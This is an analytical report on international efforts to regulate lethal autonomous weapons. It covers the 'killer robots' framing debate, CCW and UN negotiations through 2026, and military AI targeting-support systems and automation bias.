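Solovyeva and Hynek question the whole strategy of stigmatisation, which means making a weapon seem so abhorrent that states give it up. They accept that it worked against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. They argue that it fails against autonomous weapons because these are so complex that any simple, frightening description is easy to refute. They call the result "over-securitization", meaning that activists present a danger as more urgent than an expert discussion would suggest.

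As scientists, companies, officials and journalists join a cause, each describes the threat differently and nobody controls the message, a process called hybridisation. Amnesty International defined killer robots as weapons that attack human targets, while Human Rights Watch's definition covered targets of any kind. The Dutch peace organisation PAX wrote that killer robots did not exist yet, but another group said on its website that weapons able to find and kill people without human help were "already here". Only some advocates assumed that the weapons must use AI. Russia pointed to the lack of working examples when it resisted a ban in 2017, and China complained in 2018 that there was no agreed definition.

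The other is grafting, in which activists attach a new cause to something people already fear or the law already forbids. Supporters of a ban have compared autonomous weapons to weapons of mass destruction and linked them to runaway AI and to racial and gender bias in software. Journalists have linked them to the Terminator. Each link may frighten more people, but it also gives opponents another claim to rebut. In 2018 the United States answered worries about AI by pointing out that the technology could make surgery and driving safer and help soldiers avoid hitting civilians.

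This account of how a message loses focus is plausible, but Solovyeva and Hynek do not show that the loss of focus prevented a treaty. They selected statements that illustrate their argument and did not test whether confused messages made governments less willing to support a ban. The landmine campaign got its treaty with more than a thousand member organisations, several times as many as the campaign against killer robots. Its members also practised grafting, by comparing landmines to chemical weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. Solovyeva and Hynek could reply that everyone knows what a landmine is, but that would make the complexity of autonomous weapons the main obstacle, and the name and the number of voices much less important.

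Activists did not create all the confusion. Academics who criticise the campaign for its framing disagree about whether the Harpy, one of the best-known examples, counts as an autonomous weapon. Solovyeva and Hynek exclude it from their definition because it follows preset instructions and attacks radars rather than people, while Rosert and Sauer include it.

It is also unclear how far the campaign is responsible for the Terminator comparison. Solovyeva and Hynek mostly blame the media. They note that the campaign's launch statement quoted the roboticist Noel Sharkey denying that killer robots were "self-willed 'Terminator'-style robots". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who supports a ban, said that he had "failed miserably" to persuade journalists to stop using the Terminator picture. But campaigners also invited comparisons with science fiction, and it is hard to do that while controlling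 which films people think of. In 2014 the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, published articles titled "RoboCop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots".

Solovyeva and Hynek suggest an alternative to stigmatisation, a discussion among experts that aims for the minimum all states can accept. The CCW has hosted similar discussions since 2014, first in three informal meetings and then in a formal group of government experts. By late 2026, states had agreed on eleven guiding principles and a description of the weapons, but no binding rules. A more technical debate may be better informed, but this record gives little reason to think it leads to a treaty faster.

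### What an American official did with "Skynet"

In *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* (2020), Christopher Ford, then a US assistant secretary of state, accused activists of building their message around "Skynet", the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films, in order to "short-circuit debate". He asked who would not be against killer robots if that was what activists meant by the term. He then listed real weapons with autonomous functions, including naval mines and the navy's close-in guns, and remarked that "the sky hardly fell" when armed forces adopted them. A reader of Carpenter's blog had warned about this tactic in 2013.

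Ford wrote that autonomous weapons raise real ethical and policy questions, and most of his essay consists of objections unrelated to films.

He argued, for example, that human control is a matter of degree. A fighter pilot decides whether to fire, but relies on software to identify aircraft too far away to see. An autonomous weapon also poses less danger to civilians in a tank battle in an empty desert than in a city. Tests could show whether machines make more mistakes than people.

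Ford also doubted that anyone could verify a ban. Inspectors would have to examine the secret software of the most advanced weapons, and a government could change it as soon as they left. Even if a weapon needed radio permission to fire, that permission could come from another computer instead of a person. Ford expected conscientious governments to obey a ban and others to cheat, which would leave democracies at a disadvantage.

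All these objections would also apply to a "Campaign to Regulate Autonomy in Weapon Systems". Ford even criticised the phrase "meaningful human control", which does not evoke films. His essay is good evidence that the name is useful to opponents of a ban, but weak evidence that it turned anyone against one. His jokes may still have influenced readers who would have found the technical arguments dull.

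Opposition in 2026 did not depend on the name either. JURIST reports that the United States preferred voluntary rules, while Russia argued that existing law was enough. Russia also delayed the start of the conference with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

### Lasers, landmines and cluster munitions

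Three earlier bans give some idea of what a successful campaign needs. Rosert and Sauer examine blinding lasers and landmines in detail and cluster munitions more briefly.

| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel landmines | Cluster munitions | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Message** | Blinding is cruel | Mines maim civilians | They act like landmines | Machines should not decide to kill |
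| **Typical harm** | Permanent blindness | Lost limbs | Deaths and injuries from unexploded bomblets | No distinctive injury |
| **Leading states** | Sweden, France | Canada | Norway | A group of seven by 2026 |
| **Result** | CCW ban, 1995 | Separate treaty, 1997 | Separate treaty, 2008 | No treaty |

None of these campaigns relied on a nickname. "Blinding laser" and "killer robot" are similarly alarming terms, but only "blinding laser" specifies what a ban should cover.

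The laser ban is the closest precedent, because governments adopted it before armies were regularly using the weapons. Lasers also seemed futuristic in the 1970s, when diplomats discussed them as one of several "future weapons", and this made them seem less urgent than napalm. Sweden and Switzerland began pressing for a ban in 1986, and the ICRC then held four expert meetings on laser eye injuries and how blindness affects people's lives. By 1995 the technology had advanced and the United States had gone from opposing a ban to supporting one. A weapon can therefore sound like science fiction even without a nickname, and governments may still ban it.

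The ban on blinding lasers also required armies to give up little. France and Germany wanted to outlaw blinding as a method of war, but the United States and Britain insisted on covering only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. Armed forces could keep lasers for measuring distances, guiding missiles and disabling sensors, even if these sometimes blinded people by accident. It is harder to separate acceptable from unacceptable uses of autonomy, because the same software might let a weapon attack an incoming missile or a person.

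Landmines were a harder case, since most armies considered them indispensable. Campaigners published hospital data and photographs of victims, and studies disputed that the mines had much effect on the outcome of wars. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have no comparable pictures, because an explosive does the same damage whether a person or a computer chose the target. The weapons' military advantages are also harder to dispute. Rosert and Sauer list proponents' claims that the weapons can react faster than any human operator, need fewer personnel and keep working without a radio link.

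The three precedents are all successes, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a name. Depleted uranium has a sober name and obvious physical properties, but it did not get a treaty. The nickname is only one of many differences between autonomous weapons and landmines.

### Could another name have produced a treaty?

Under the CCW's consensus rule, a single government can block a treaty, so Russia could have blocked one even if a drier name had persuaded thirty more states to support it. The absence of a treaty is therefore almost no evidence that the name failed. Blaming the name would require showing that it made the United States or Russia more hostile to a treaty, and nobody has shown that. Ford points out that governments such as Russia's are largely immune to pressure from activists, which would be true under any name.

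Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions avoided the consensus rule by leaving the CCW. The landmine talks allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority and gave full voting rights only to states that supported a ban. China, India and Russia stayed away, and the United States took part but tried to weaken the text. Even so, Rosert and Sauer wrote in 2020 that the resulting treaty had almost completely ended the use, production and trade of these mines, partly because it influenced countries that had not joined.

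In 2020 they advised against a similar move for autonomous weapons, because there were too few supporters and no influential state led them. They suggested pressing for majority votes within the CCW instead, which they thought the convention permits. Some of those conditions have changed. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding agreement in 2026. Only 25 states backed the declaration on cluster munitions before Norway took that process elsewhere, compared with 98 in the campaign's latest count. Theorists of norms often estimate that a new rule starts to spread rapidly once about a third of all states, or roughly 64, support it. But a government that is "open to negotiating" in Geneva may not be willing to join talks without the major military powers.

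The name could matter more in a separate treaty process than it does in the CCW. Each government would have to decide whether to take part, and newspapers and voters in democracies could influence that decision. A phrase that attracts the press would help, provided that the draft treaty defined the weapons more exactly than the phrase does. It would do much less to bring in the countries with the most advanced weapons, which could stay out, as several major powers did with the landmine treaty.

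## Which words do governments dispute at the United Nations, and do the words move votes?

Diplomats at the UN argue over words such as "lethal", "control" and "instrument", which determine what a treaty would cover and whether it would bind anyone. They spend little time on the phrase "killer robots". Vague wording attracts more governments to a proposal, but the United States and Russia have continued to oppose a treaty even after other states accepted many of their changes to the text.

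In 2019, CCW members adopted eleven guiding principles, one of which is that technologies in this area "should not be anthropomorphized" in policymaking, meaning that governments should not treat them as if they were human. The principle does not mention the popular name "killer robots", but that name is an obvious example of anthropomorphizing because it makes the machine the killer.

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) later put the same idea into legal language. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), places obligations under the law of war "on States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines", and adds that people cannot transfer their responsibility to a machine. Campaigners can readily accept this, since one of their main fears is that nobody will be held responsible for a machine's mistakes.

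### "Lethal"

How to describe the weapons was a much harder question. Varella (2024), in *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW*, reported that the experts mainly debated this when they met in August 2024. They were still working on it two years later, in their final week.

By then the GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had proposed adding "with lethal force" to the description. The United Nations' automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), covers part of the debate on 1 September 2026. Israel, Japan and Greece supported the addition. Belgium objected that it could exclude cyber weapons and "less than lethal" weapons. Denmark pointed out that the rules of war governing weapons contain no test of lethality. Norway, Canada, Belgium and Denmark could accept "with force" as a compromise.

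Japan argued that the extra words would exclude nothing, because another paragraph already dealt with attacks that kill nobody. The description in the December draft covered even weapons that an army could use only to damage objects or injure people. If Japan was right, the addition was unnecessary. Delegations that cared about it may have thought a government could one day use "lethal" to argue that its weapon fell outside the rules.

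The final description does refer to loss of life, but the chair limited the effect of those words. Another United Nations transcript records that he read out an agreed understanding shortly before the group adopted the text. Under this understanding, the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description, including the manner of attack, and a weapon's purpose or primary function does not matter. The description therefore covers a drone that can kill, even when its operator sends it to destroy an empty truck.

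Governments' views on the word "lethal" partly matched their views on a treaty. Israel and Japan wanted the narrower wording and later resisted binding rules, while Belgium wanted broader wording and helped lead the push for a treaty. Canada is an exception because it joined the United States in proposing voluntary principles for autonomous weapons in 2022, but preferred "force" to "lethal force" in 2026.

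### "Fully"

A definition that covers only "fully" autonomous weapons can exclude nearly everything that armies want to own. China's position paper of 2018 shows how. It listed five basic characteristics of LAWS:

- The weapon is lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control during the entire task.
- Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets.
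- It learns from its surroundings and develops abilities that people did not expect.

China called the third characteristic "impossibility for termination". Few commanders would want a weapon that they could not stop and that attacked their own troops as readily as the enemy's. Existing law also forbids indiscriminate attacks. China could therefore support a ban on such weapons, and its armed forces would give up almost nothing.

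Britain also set a high threshold for calling a system autonomous. At a 2017 meeting, it described an autonomous system as one "able to understand a high level of intent" and work out how to achieve it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 4*. No weapon at the time came close to meeting that description. At the same meeting, France referred to weapons that have no human supervision once activated, a much lower threshold.

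In 2022 seven European governments, including France and Germany, tried to get around the problem by proposing two sets of rules. One would have outlawed fully autonomous lethal weapons "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command", and the other would have regulated other weapons with autonomous functions. The ban alone would probably have changed little, but the regulations could have affected weapons that armies actually use.

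The GGE's December draft described LAWS without using the word "fully". To fit the description, a weapon only had to identify, select and attack its target without intervention by a human operator. China still tried to keep the description narrow. In September 2026 it objected to wording that would have excluded a weapon only if people chose both its target and the moment of attack. China pointed out that weapons that go off only when something triggers them have existed since the First World War. Their operators cannot know the moment of attack in advance, so the wording would have covered many weapons that China does not consider autonomous.

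### "Control" and "judgment"

The British group Article 36 introduced "meaningful human control" to the debate in 2013. It kept the phrase vague to start a discussion about what people should control and how. Over the following decade, governments gave it different meanings. Some treated control as a moral duty, because only a person can appreciate the value of a life. France, Germany and others saw it mainly as a way to comply with the law. Israel argued in 2018 that "humans are always those who decide", which would mean that every weapon is already under human control and no new rule is necessary.

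This vagueness made the idea easy to endorse but hard to turn into a rule. Governments could not agree on what "meaningful" required, so the word gradually dropped out of most official texts.

The United States prefers the word "judgment" to "control". The Pentagon's directive "Autonomy in Weapon Systems" requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person can exercise judgment entirely before an attack, whereas "control" suggests that someone can still intervene. For example, the person who programs the Harpy, a drone that hunts radars, uses judgment before launch, but nobody supervises its choice of target afterwards.

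The December draft combined the two terms, requiring "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By the following September the phrase had apparently become "control and human judgment", which both the chair and the Turkish delegate used. Because "human" is now next to "judgment" only, a government could try to argue that software may exercise the control, although Human Rights Watch reads the text as requiring humans to exercise both.

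Türkiye accepted the phrase with a reservation. Its delegate said the phrase set no standard beyond existing law and did not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use.

Russia appears to have softened its position on the campaigners' favourite phrase. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* describes an earlier session at which both countries objected to references to human control. But in September 2026, at a meeting to prepare for the review conference, Russia's delegate called human control an important element in obeying the law. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript, shows that he wanted each state to choose its own forms of control. On those terms, Russia could accept the phrase without committing itself to anything. The delegate also said that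 Russia's position on regulating the weapons "remains unchanged".

### A class of weapon or a function

Supporters of a treaty have generally wanted a definition, because states need to specify what they want to prohibit. In its statement *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), the United States preferred to identify "general characteristics", arguing that this approach was more flexible and that technology was still changing. Flexibility is useful to a government designing new weapons, but it is also reasonable to want it in a treaty that should last for decades.

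The September 2026 description combines both approaches. It covers the class of weapons that can find and attack targets without human intervention, but excludes a weapon when the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen a specific target or group of targets. The same drone can therefore count as a LAWS in one attack but not in another.

Much of the argument on 1 September was about this exclusion. Norway illustrated it using the examples of an enemy vehicle with a particular licence plate and "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road". A person who picks out either of these has selected the target, but if the person tells the weapon to look for enemy tanks, the weapon selects the target.

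Norway wanted the exclusion to apply only if people had determined the circumstances of the attack as well as chosen the target, because circumstances can change before the weapon arrives. Israel replied that the critical human judgment is complete once someone has chosen the target. Singapore doubted that anyone could determine the circumstances, since an operator can't control the weather or the enemy's actions. It suggested requiring people to take into account the circumstances they anticipate instead.

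This dispute affects which weapons the new rules would cover. Suppose an operator chooses a particular truck, and an hour later the truck is parked outside a school. On Israel's view, the weapon that destroys it is not a LAWS, but on Norway's view it might be, in which case the new rules would apply.

### Which definitions include the Harpy?

The Harpy is a useful test case because it is simple but clearly able to attack by itself.

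| Definition | Is the Harpy included? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon directive | Yes | It selects and attacks a radar without further human action |
| France, 2017 | Yes, if read literally | Nobody supervises it after launch |
| Norway, 2017 | Probably | It attacks alone, but the definition requires "lethal force" |
| Britain, 2017 | No | It follows instructions and does not understand intent |
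| China, 2018 | No | It cannot learn, and it attacks only certain signals |
| GGE draft, December 2025 | Yes | Setting a target's parameters does not exclude a weapon, nor does destroying objects |
| GGE description, September 2026 | Probably | It is capable of killing, and it chooses the particular radar |

The answer for September 2026 depends on what the operator knows. The exclusion probably applies if intelligence officers have located a particular radar and the operator programs the Harpy to destroy it. The exclusion does not apply if the operator tells the Harpy to attack any radar of a certain type within 50 kilometres. The chair understood that a weapon still fits the description when it chooses for itself among a category of targets.

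A treaty could cover the Harpy without banning it. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and allowing other autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. These are less likely to be civilian than a bus, which may carry soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon. Under the ICRC's rules, an army could therefore keep the Harpy if the weapon attacked only military radars.

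That condition is hard to meet because, as the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* points out, an attacker has a duty to verify the specific object, not just its category. Rocket launchers are lawful targets, but the attacker must still check whether a sensor has detected a launcher or "an ice-cream van". A signal on the right frequency is evidence of an enemy radar but not proof.

### Hopeful stories from the United States

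American officials have sometimes told stories about these weapons too, but favourable ones. Written US submissions to the talks between 2014 and 2022 presented autonomous weapons as machines that protect people, carry out their commanders' wishes and shoot more accurately than any human. In 2018 the United States gave the Patriot and two naval defence systems as examples. In 2021 it wrote that lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) should "effectuate the intent of commanders and operators".

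The *Terminator* films also contain machines like this. In the second film, people reprogram a Terminator to protect a boy from a more advanced machine sent to kill him. Both sides of the debate can therefore draw images from science fiction, and a reference to the Terminator is not necessarily an argument for a ban.

The resemblance is not evidence that the films influenced American policy, because any government defending a weapon is likely to say that it protects people and obeys orders, and missile defences do protect ships' crews. The submissions do show that official language can avoid the term "killer robots" and still not be neutral. A delegate who pictures a machine stopping a missile will probably think differently about human control from one who pictures a machine hunting a person, even if both use the term LAWS.

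### What disappeared in September

Officially, the experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026. The chair had proposed stopping the clock that evening, and according to Human Rights Watch the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day.

In those last hours, the report lost several provisions that many states supported. Human Rights Watch attributes the changes to "certain states, including Russia and the United States". The final version:

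- no longer refers to the design and development of the weapons;
- covers only international humanitarian law, the law of war, instead of all international law;
- omits ethical considerations;
- omits requirements that the weapons be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

Without a reference to design and development, a treaty based on the text might restrict how armies use the weapons but not whether they build or stockpile them. The narrower reference to law matters mainly outside war. Human rights law sets much stricter limits on police use of force, and the ICRC warned that autonomous weapons designed to target people could spread to law enforcement.

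The Washington Post reported that the two countries also removed a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI (IANS, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, 2026). According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's summary of the Post's account, the United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and made changes so quickly that smaller delegations struggled to keep up (谭, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* ["US and Russia reportedly weaken safety clauses in UN talks on AI weapons"], 2026).

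The Post relied on documents and three unnamed people, and Xinhua has an obvious interest in embarrassing the US government. But Austria's delegate publicly gave a similar account a week later, complaining of deleted paragraphs and "partly fundamental changes" that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute.

Several of the deleted provisions resembled the Pentagon's own rules. The 2023 version of its directive, for example, relies on human judgment in checking autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. American diplomats are therefore unlikely to have simply found the words unclear. They may have accepted the safeguards as national policy but not wanted other countries to hold the United States to them. They may also have expected the policy to change. President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days, but the government had not published a new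 version by late September.

Opponents of a treaty also did much of the talking. Automated Decision Research monitors the talks for Stop Killer Robots. Its *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) found that 53 states had spoken at the final session by the last morning. Only Russia, the United States and South Korea had spoken ten times or more, and all three later resisted binding rules. At the March session, Austria and Brazil were among the five most frequent speakers. Speaking often can reflect the size of a delegation, but it also suggests that governments hoping to avoid a treaty still thought its wording was worth disputing.

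### The General Assembly votes

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, so its votes show more clearly how many governments want action. Its resolutions on these weapons go first to the First Committee, where every member state can vote.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | US vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
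| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

The resolutions became more demanding over these four years, but support hardly changed. In 2023 states asked the UN secretary-general to collect their views and write a report. In 2024 they arranged consultations in New York, and in 2025 they urged the CCW to finish its draft with a view to future negotiations. The 2026 resolution asked the CCW to begin negotiating "an instrument" on these weapons, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

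All four resolutions used the official name, so we can't use the votes to test whether the term "killer robots" affects support. But governments can change sides even when the name stays the same. The United States voted for the resolutions under President Biden and against them under President Trump. In 2026, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel joined it in voting no.

The American reversal is an imperfect test of whether wording moves votes, because the 2025 resolution asked for more than the 2024 one. The Trump administration also opposed many other UN resolutions. Still, most governments voted for both texts, and a new president is a more plausible explanation for the American change than a few new phrases.

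Alliances probably mattered as well. In 2023 Mali voted against the resolution alongside Russia. Mali was not developing such weapons, but its government relied on Russian fighters.

The figure of 163 may overstate support for a treaty, because the resolution called for "an instrument", which could mean a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. Other counts that used different wording are lower.

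| What states supported | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Negotiations on "an instrument" (First Committee vote, October 2026) | 163 |
| A legally binding instrument in general (Automated Decision Research, September 2026) | 130 |
| A legally binding instrument at the review conference (Stop Killer Robots, November 2026) | 98 |
| Negotiations based on the GGE's draft (Automated Decision Research, September 2026) | 76 |

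These figures are not directly comparable. All 193 UN members can vote in the First Committee, but only 128 states belong to the CCW. Automated Decision Research compiled its figures from statements made over several years, and some of the 76 states have never explicitly supported a binding treaty. The 76 states also endorsed versions of the draft from before last-minute deletions weakened it, so we don't know how many would negotiate on the basis of the final text.

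Even so, differences in who was counted probably don't explain the whole gap between 163 and 98. Some governments are willing to negotiate as long as they don't have to say whether the result will be law, so the wording does affect votes. But "legally binding" changes what a government would have to do, whereas replacing "killer robots" with LAWS changes only the name. In the terms used for surveys, the effect of "legally binding" is a response to content, not a label effect.

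### The review conference of November 2026

Before the review conference, governments had to agree on a mandate, the instructions for the next round of talks. Their proposals differed mainly in what the experts would do, what they would produce and how long they would have.

The seven states that led the push for a binding agreement, including Austria and Brazil, made the most ambitious proposal. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, reported that they wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. A protocol is a binding addition to the CCW, like the one on blinding lasers. The proposal would have left specific prohibitions to the negotiators.

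Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower schedule, in which the experts would negotiate for 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 and produce a draft protocol by the end. Stop Killer Robots preferred a one-year deadline and said that a mandate aiming for less than a protocol would be "a meaningless waste of resources".

Russia wanted the expert group to remain a "forum for discussions". It objected to the agenda on the first day of the conference, 16 November, and blocked formal negotiations all week, according to news reports that Stanciuc summarised. It also kept out observers, including the European Union. The other delegations continued informally to get around its veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

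Russia and the United States resisted binding rules, and two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel had too. France proposed a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts. Germany supported an "international instrument", a term that sounds weightier than "guidelines" but does not commit anyone to a protocol.

The conference ended on 21 November with states agreeing to "elaborate" an instrument under international humanitarian law. The experts must report back in 2028. The mandate does not settle whether the instrument will be legally binding.

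| | Seven states | Schialer | United States | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Negotiate | Negotiate | Continue talks | "Elaborate" |
| **Product** | Protocol | Protocol | Optional guidelines | Instrument of undecided legal force |
| **Deadline** | 2027 | 2028 | Five more years | 2028 |

"Elaborate" is stronger than the wording of the previous mandate, from 2023, under which the experts only had to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument. Now they are supposed to produce the instrument itself. But "elaborate" is weaker than "negotiate", and an opponent could take part in the talks for two years without conceding that it was writing a treaty.

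Supporters of binding rules gave up the words "negotiate" and "protocol" and in return kept the 2028 deadline that Schialer had proposed. They softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass was either half full or half empty, ABC News reported. A diplomat quoted by Agence France-Presse, in a report published by Geo News, said military powers had created many obstacles to a protocol but that "at least it remains a possibility".

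### Do wording or interests explain the positions?

Nobody appears to have run an experiment in which diplomats received the same proposal under different names. The evidence comes from what governments did as words, presidents and weapons changed, often at the same time. It mostly suggests that votes depend less on wording than on interests, meaning the military advantages a government hopes to gain or keep and the relationships it wants to protect.

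In 2023 the US State Department said that it was "not the right time" to negotiate a binding instrument and pointed to basic disagreements among states in the expert group, Breaking Defense (2023) reported. By September 2026 those states had settled one of their main disputes by agreeing on a description of the weapons. The United States then voted against negotiations and asked for five more years of talks. If unclear terms had been the main obstacle, this agreement should have made the United States more willing to negotiate.

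The same article also gives a more lasting reason for the American position, which is the fear that a treaty would hold back only the countries that obeyed it. Ford had expressed this fear too. Better wording cannot remove that fear unless it also makes cheating easier to detect.

Agreement on the September text was weaker than it seemed. Türkiye joined the consensus but insisted that the text should not become the basis for a binding instrument. EJIL: Talk! subtitled its analysis "Consensus Without Agreement?" The United States could therefore still say that basic disagreements remained, though these were now mostly about whether to have a treaty at all.

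Interests explain the positions of Russia, Israel and the United States fairly well, but those of the governments in the middle less well. They can be too easy an explanation, because almost any position looks self-interested afterwards. Having an arms industry does not reliably predict a government's view. France and Germany export weapons, yet they looked for a compromise in November, while Britain resisted binding rules. Governments also differ in their legal traditions, alliances and how much attention they pay to campaigners at home.

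Wording probably matters most to the governments in the middle. France and Germany could support "an instrument" without deciding how much of it would be binding, which helped keep them in an agreement with both Austria and the United States. An early demand for a protocol might have forced them to choose. By 2028 the experts will have to replace "instrument" with something more definite, and they will then lose the ambiguity that made November's agreement possible.

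## Does the focus on killer robots hide AI that advises commanders?

Armed forces have adopted software that proposes targets while diplomats have spent years discussing weapons that fire without human input. The UN talks largely leave out the targeting software, and people in nine countries find it more acceptable than AI that kills by itself. But nobody has shown that the name "killer robots" caused either. The most relevant experiments tested whether one fear about AI displaces another and found little sign that it does.

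Critics argue that the name "killer robots" makes people think of machines that fire by themselves, so decision-support systems get less attention. They say governments then feel less pressure to regulate those systems, which spread with fewer safeguards as a result. Any step in this argument could be wrong. For example, journalists could cover both subjects, or governments could choose not to regulate targeting software because they value it, whatever the press reports.

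The law of war applies to every attack, so it is also an exaggeration to say that the software spreads without rules. A commander must try to verify a target whether a person or a program proposed it. There is no binding rule written specifically for decision-support systems, but there is none for autonomous weapons either, after 13 years of international attention.

### How advice can decide an attack

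Many decision-support systems have nothing to do with choosing targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists uses such as planning routes, allocating supplies and deciding which wounded soldiers to treat first. The worry is software that suggests whom or what to attack, because it can largely determine the result even when a person approves every attack.

Human review can become less reliable when officers have more targets to check. Suppose ten officers each spend eight hours a day reviewing targets proposed by a program. If the program proposes 400 targets a day, they can spend 12 minutes on each, but if it proposes 4,000, they have only 72 seconds. Suppose also that one proposal in ten is wrong, and that the officers catch 80 per cent of the errors at the slower pace but only half at the faster one. They would approve 8 bad targets a day at the slower pace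 and 200 at the faster one. Ten times as many proposals would then lead to 25 times as many mistaken approvals, even though an officer reviewed every target.

The software also affects what its users look at. If it scores possible targets, someone must decide the minimum score for making the list, and a lower threshold produces a longer list with more mistakes. The officer who approves a target may have had no say in that choice. The program can also fail to flag a change, such as families moving into a former barracks, and an officer who relies on it for this may never check.

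Automation bias, or excessive reliance on a machine, can get worse when the software is good. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has checked many correct suggestions has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

Good performance in one place may not justify trusting the software in another. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the example of a model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests and misidentifies them in a desert. They also warn that the performance of systems that advise commanders may change over time in ways operators cannot detect.

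Too little trust can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the result.

### What is known about Gaza and Iran

Israel's army has publicly acknowledged using Gospel, a system that helps analysts find buildings and other sites to attack in Gaza. A second system, Lavender, processes information about people, and accounts of it conflict.

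In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that the army's Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

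Kahn and colleagues consider the early reports of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect", citing a later Washington Post investigation. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected how much certainty its commanders required before an attack. Their comments are in a footnote and they did not investigate the matter themselves, so the footnote does not settle the dispute.

The disagreement is mostly about who was responsible. If the officers told +972 the truth, human approval was nearly a formality. If Kahn and colleagues are right, commanders decided how much doubt to accept, and the software let them apply that decision to a great many people. Neither account involves an autonomous weapon, so a ban on killer robots would not have prevented these attacks.

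The American case is the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and uses image recognition to help find targets. Before 2026, a US Army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The smaller staff is more efficient, but it includes far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

During the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a Bloomberg report, say such software was key to how the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short time. Jungherr and colleagues write that reports of civilian casualties increased concern about the use of algorithms in combat.

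These accounts omit how many of the targets the software proposed and how long anyone spent checking them, the details a critic would most want to know. Without them, readers cannot tell from reports of civilian deaths whether the software, the underlying intelligence or the commanders were at fault.

### Do officers trust the software too much?

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, for automation bias. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge whether each picture showed their own country's aircraft or an enemy's, using the shapes of the wings and tail. They then usually received advice from what they believed was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries,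 who had done the same task in 2022.

On the easier pictures, members of the public changed their answer to follow wrong advice from the AI in 9 per cent of trials, and cadets did so in 3.9 per cent. These percentages understate the bias because they are shares of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. In trials with wrong advice, the researchers estimated that 18 per cent of the public's answers and 8 per cent of the cadets' showed automation bias, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

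Part of the gap may reflect skill. In the practice round, which had no time limit, the public got only 52 per cent of the pictures right, barely better than chance, while the cadets got 77 per cent. People have good reason to take advice when they are guessing. The adjusted estimates account for practice scores, but five practice pictures are a rough measure of ability.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that distrust was much more common than excessive trust. This is doubtful because the calculation for the public seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a person's first answer. People who keep a correct answer after the AI confirms it are not rejecting advice. The calculation covers 1,592 trials, which is about the number of all easy trials with AI advice (702 people × 5 pictures ×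 45 per cent ≈ 1,580).

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser, whether AI or human, had undergone extensive testing. This is sensible if the claim is true, but it also means that an army could lead its officers to trust a poor system by describing it as well tested.

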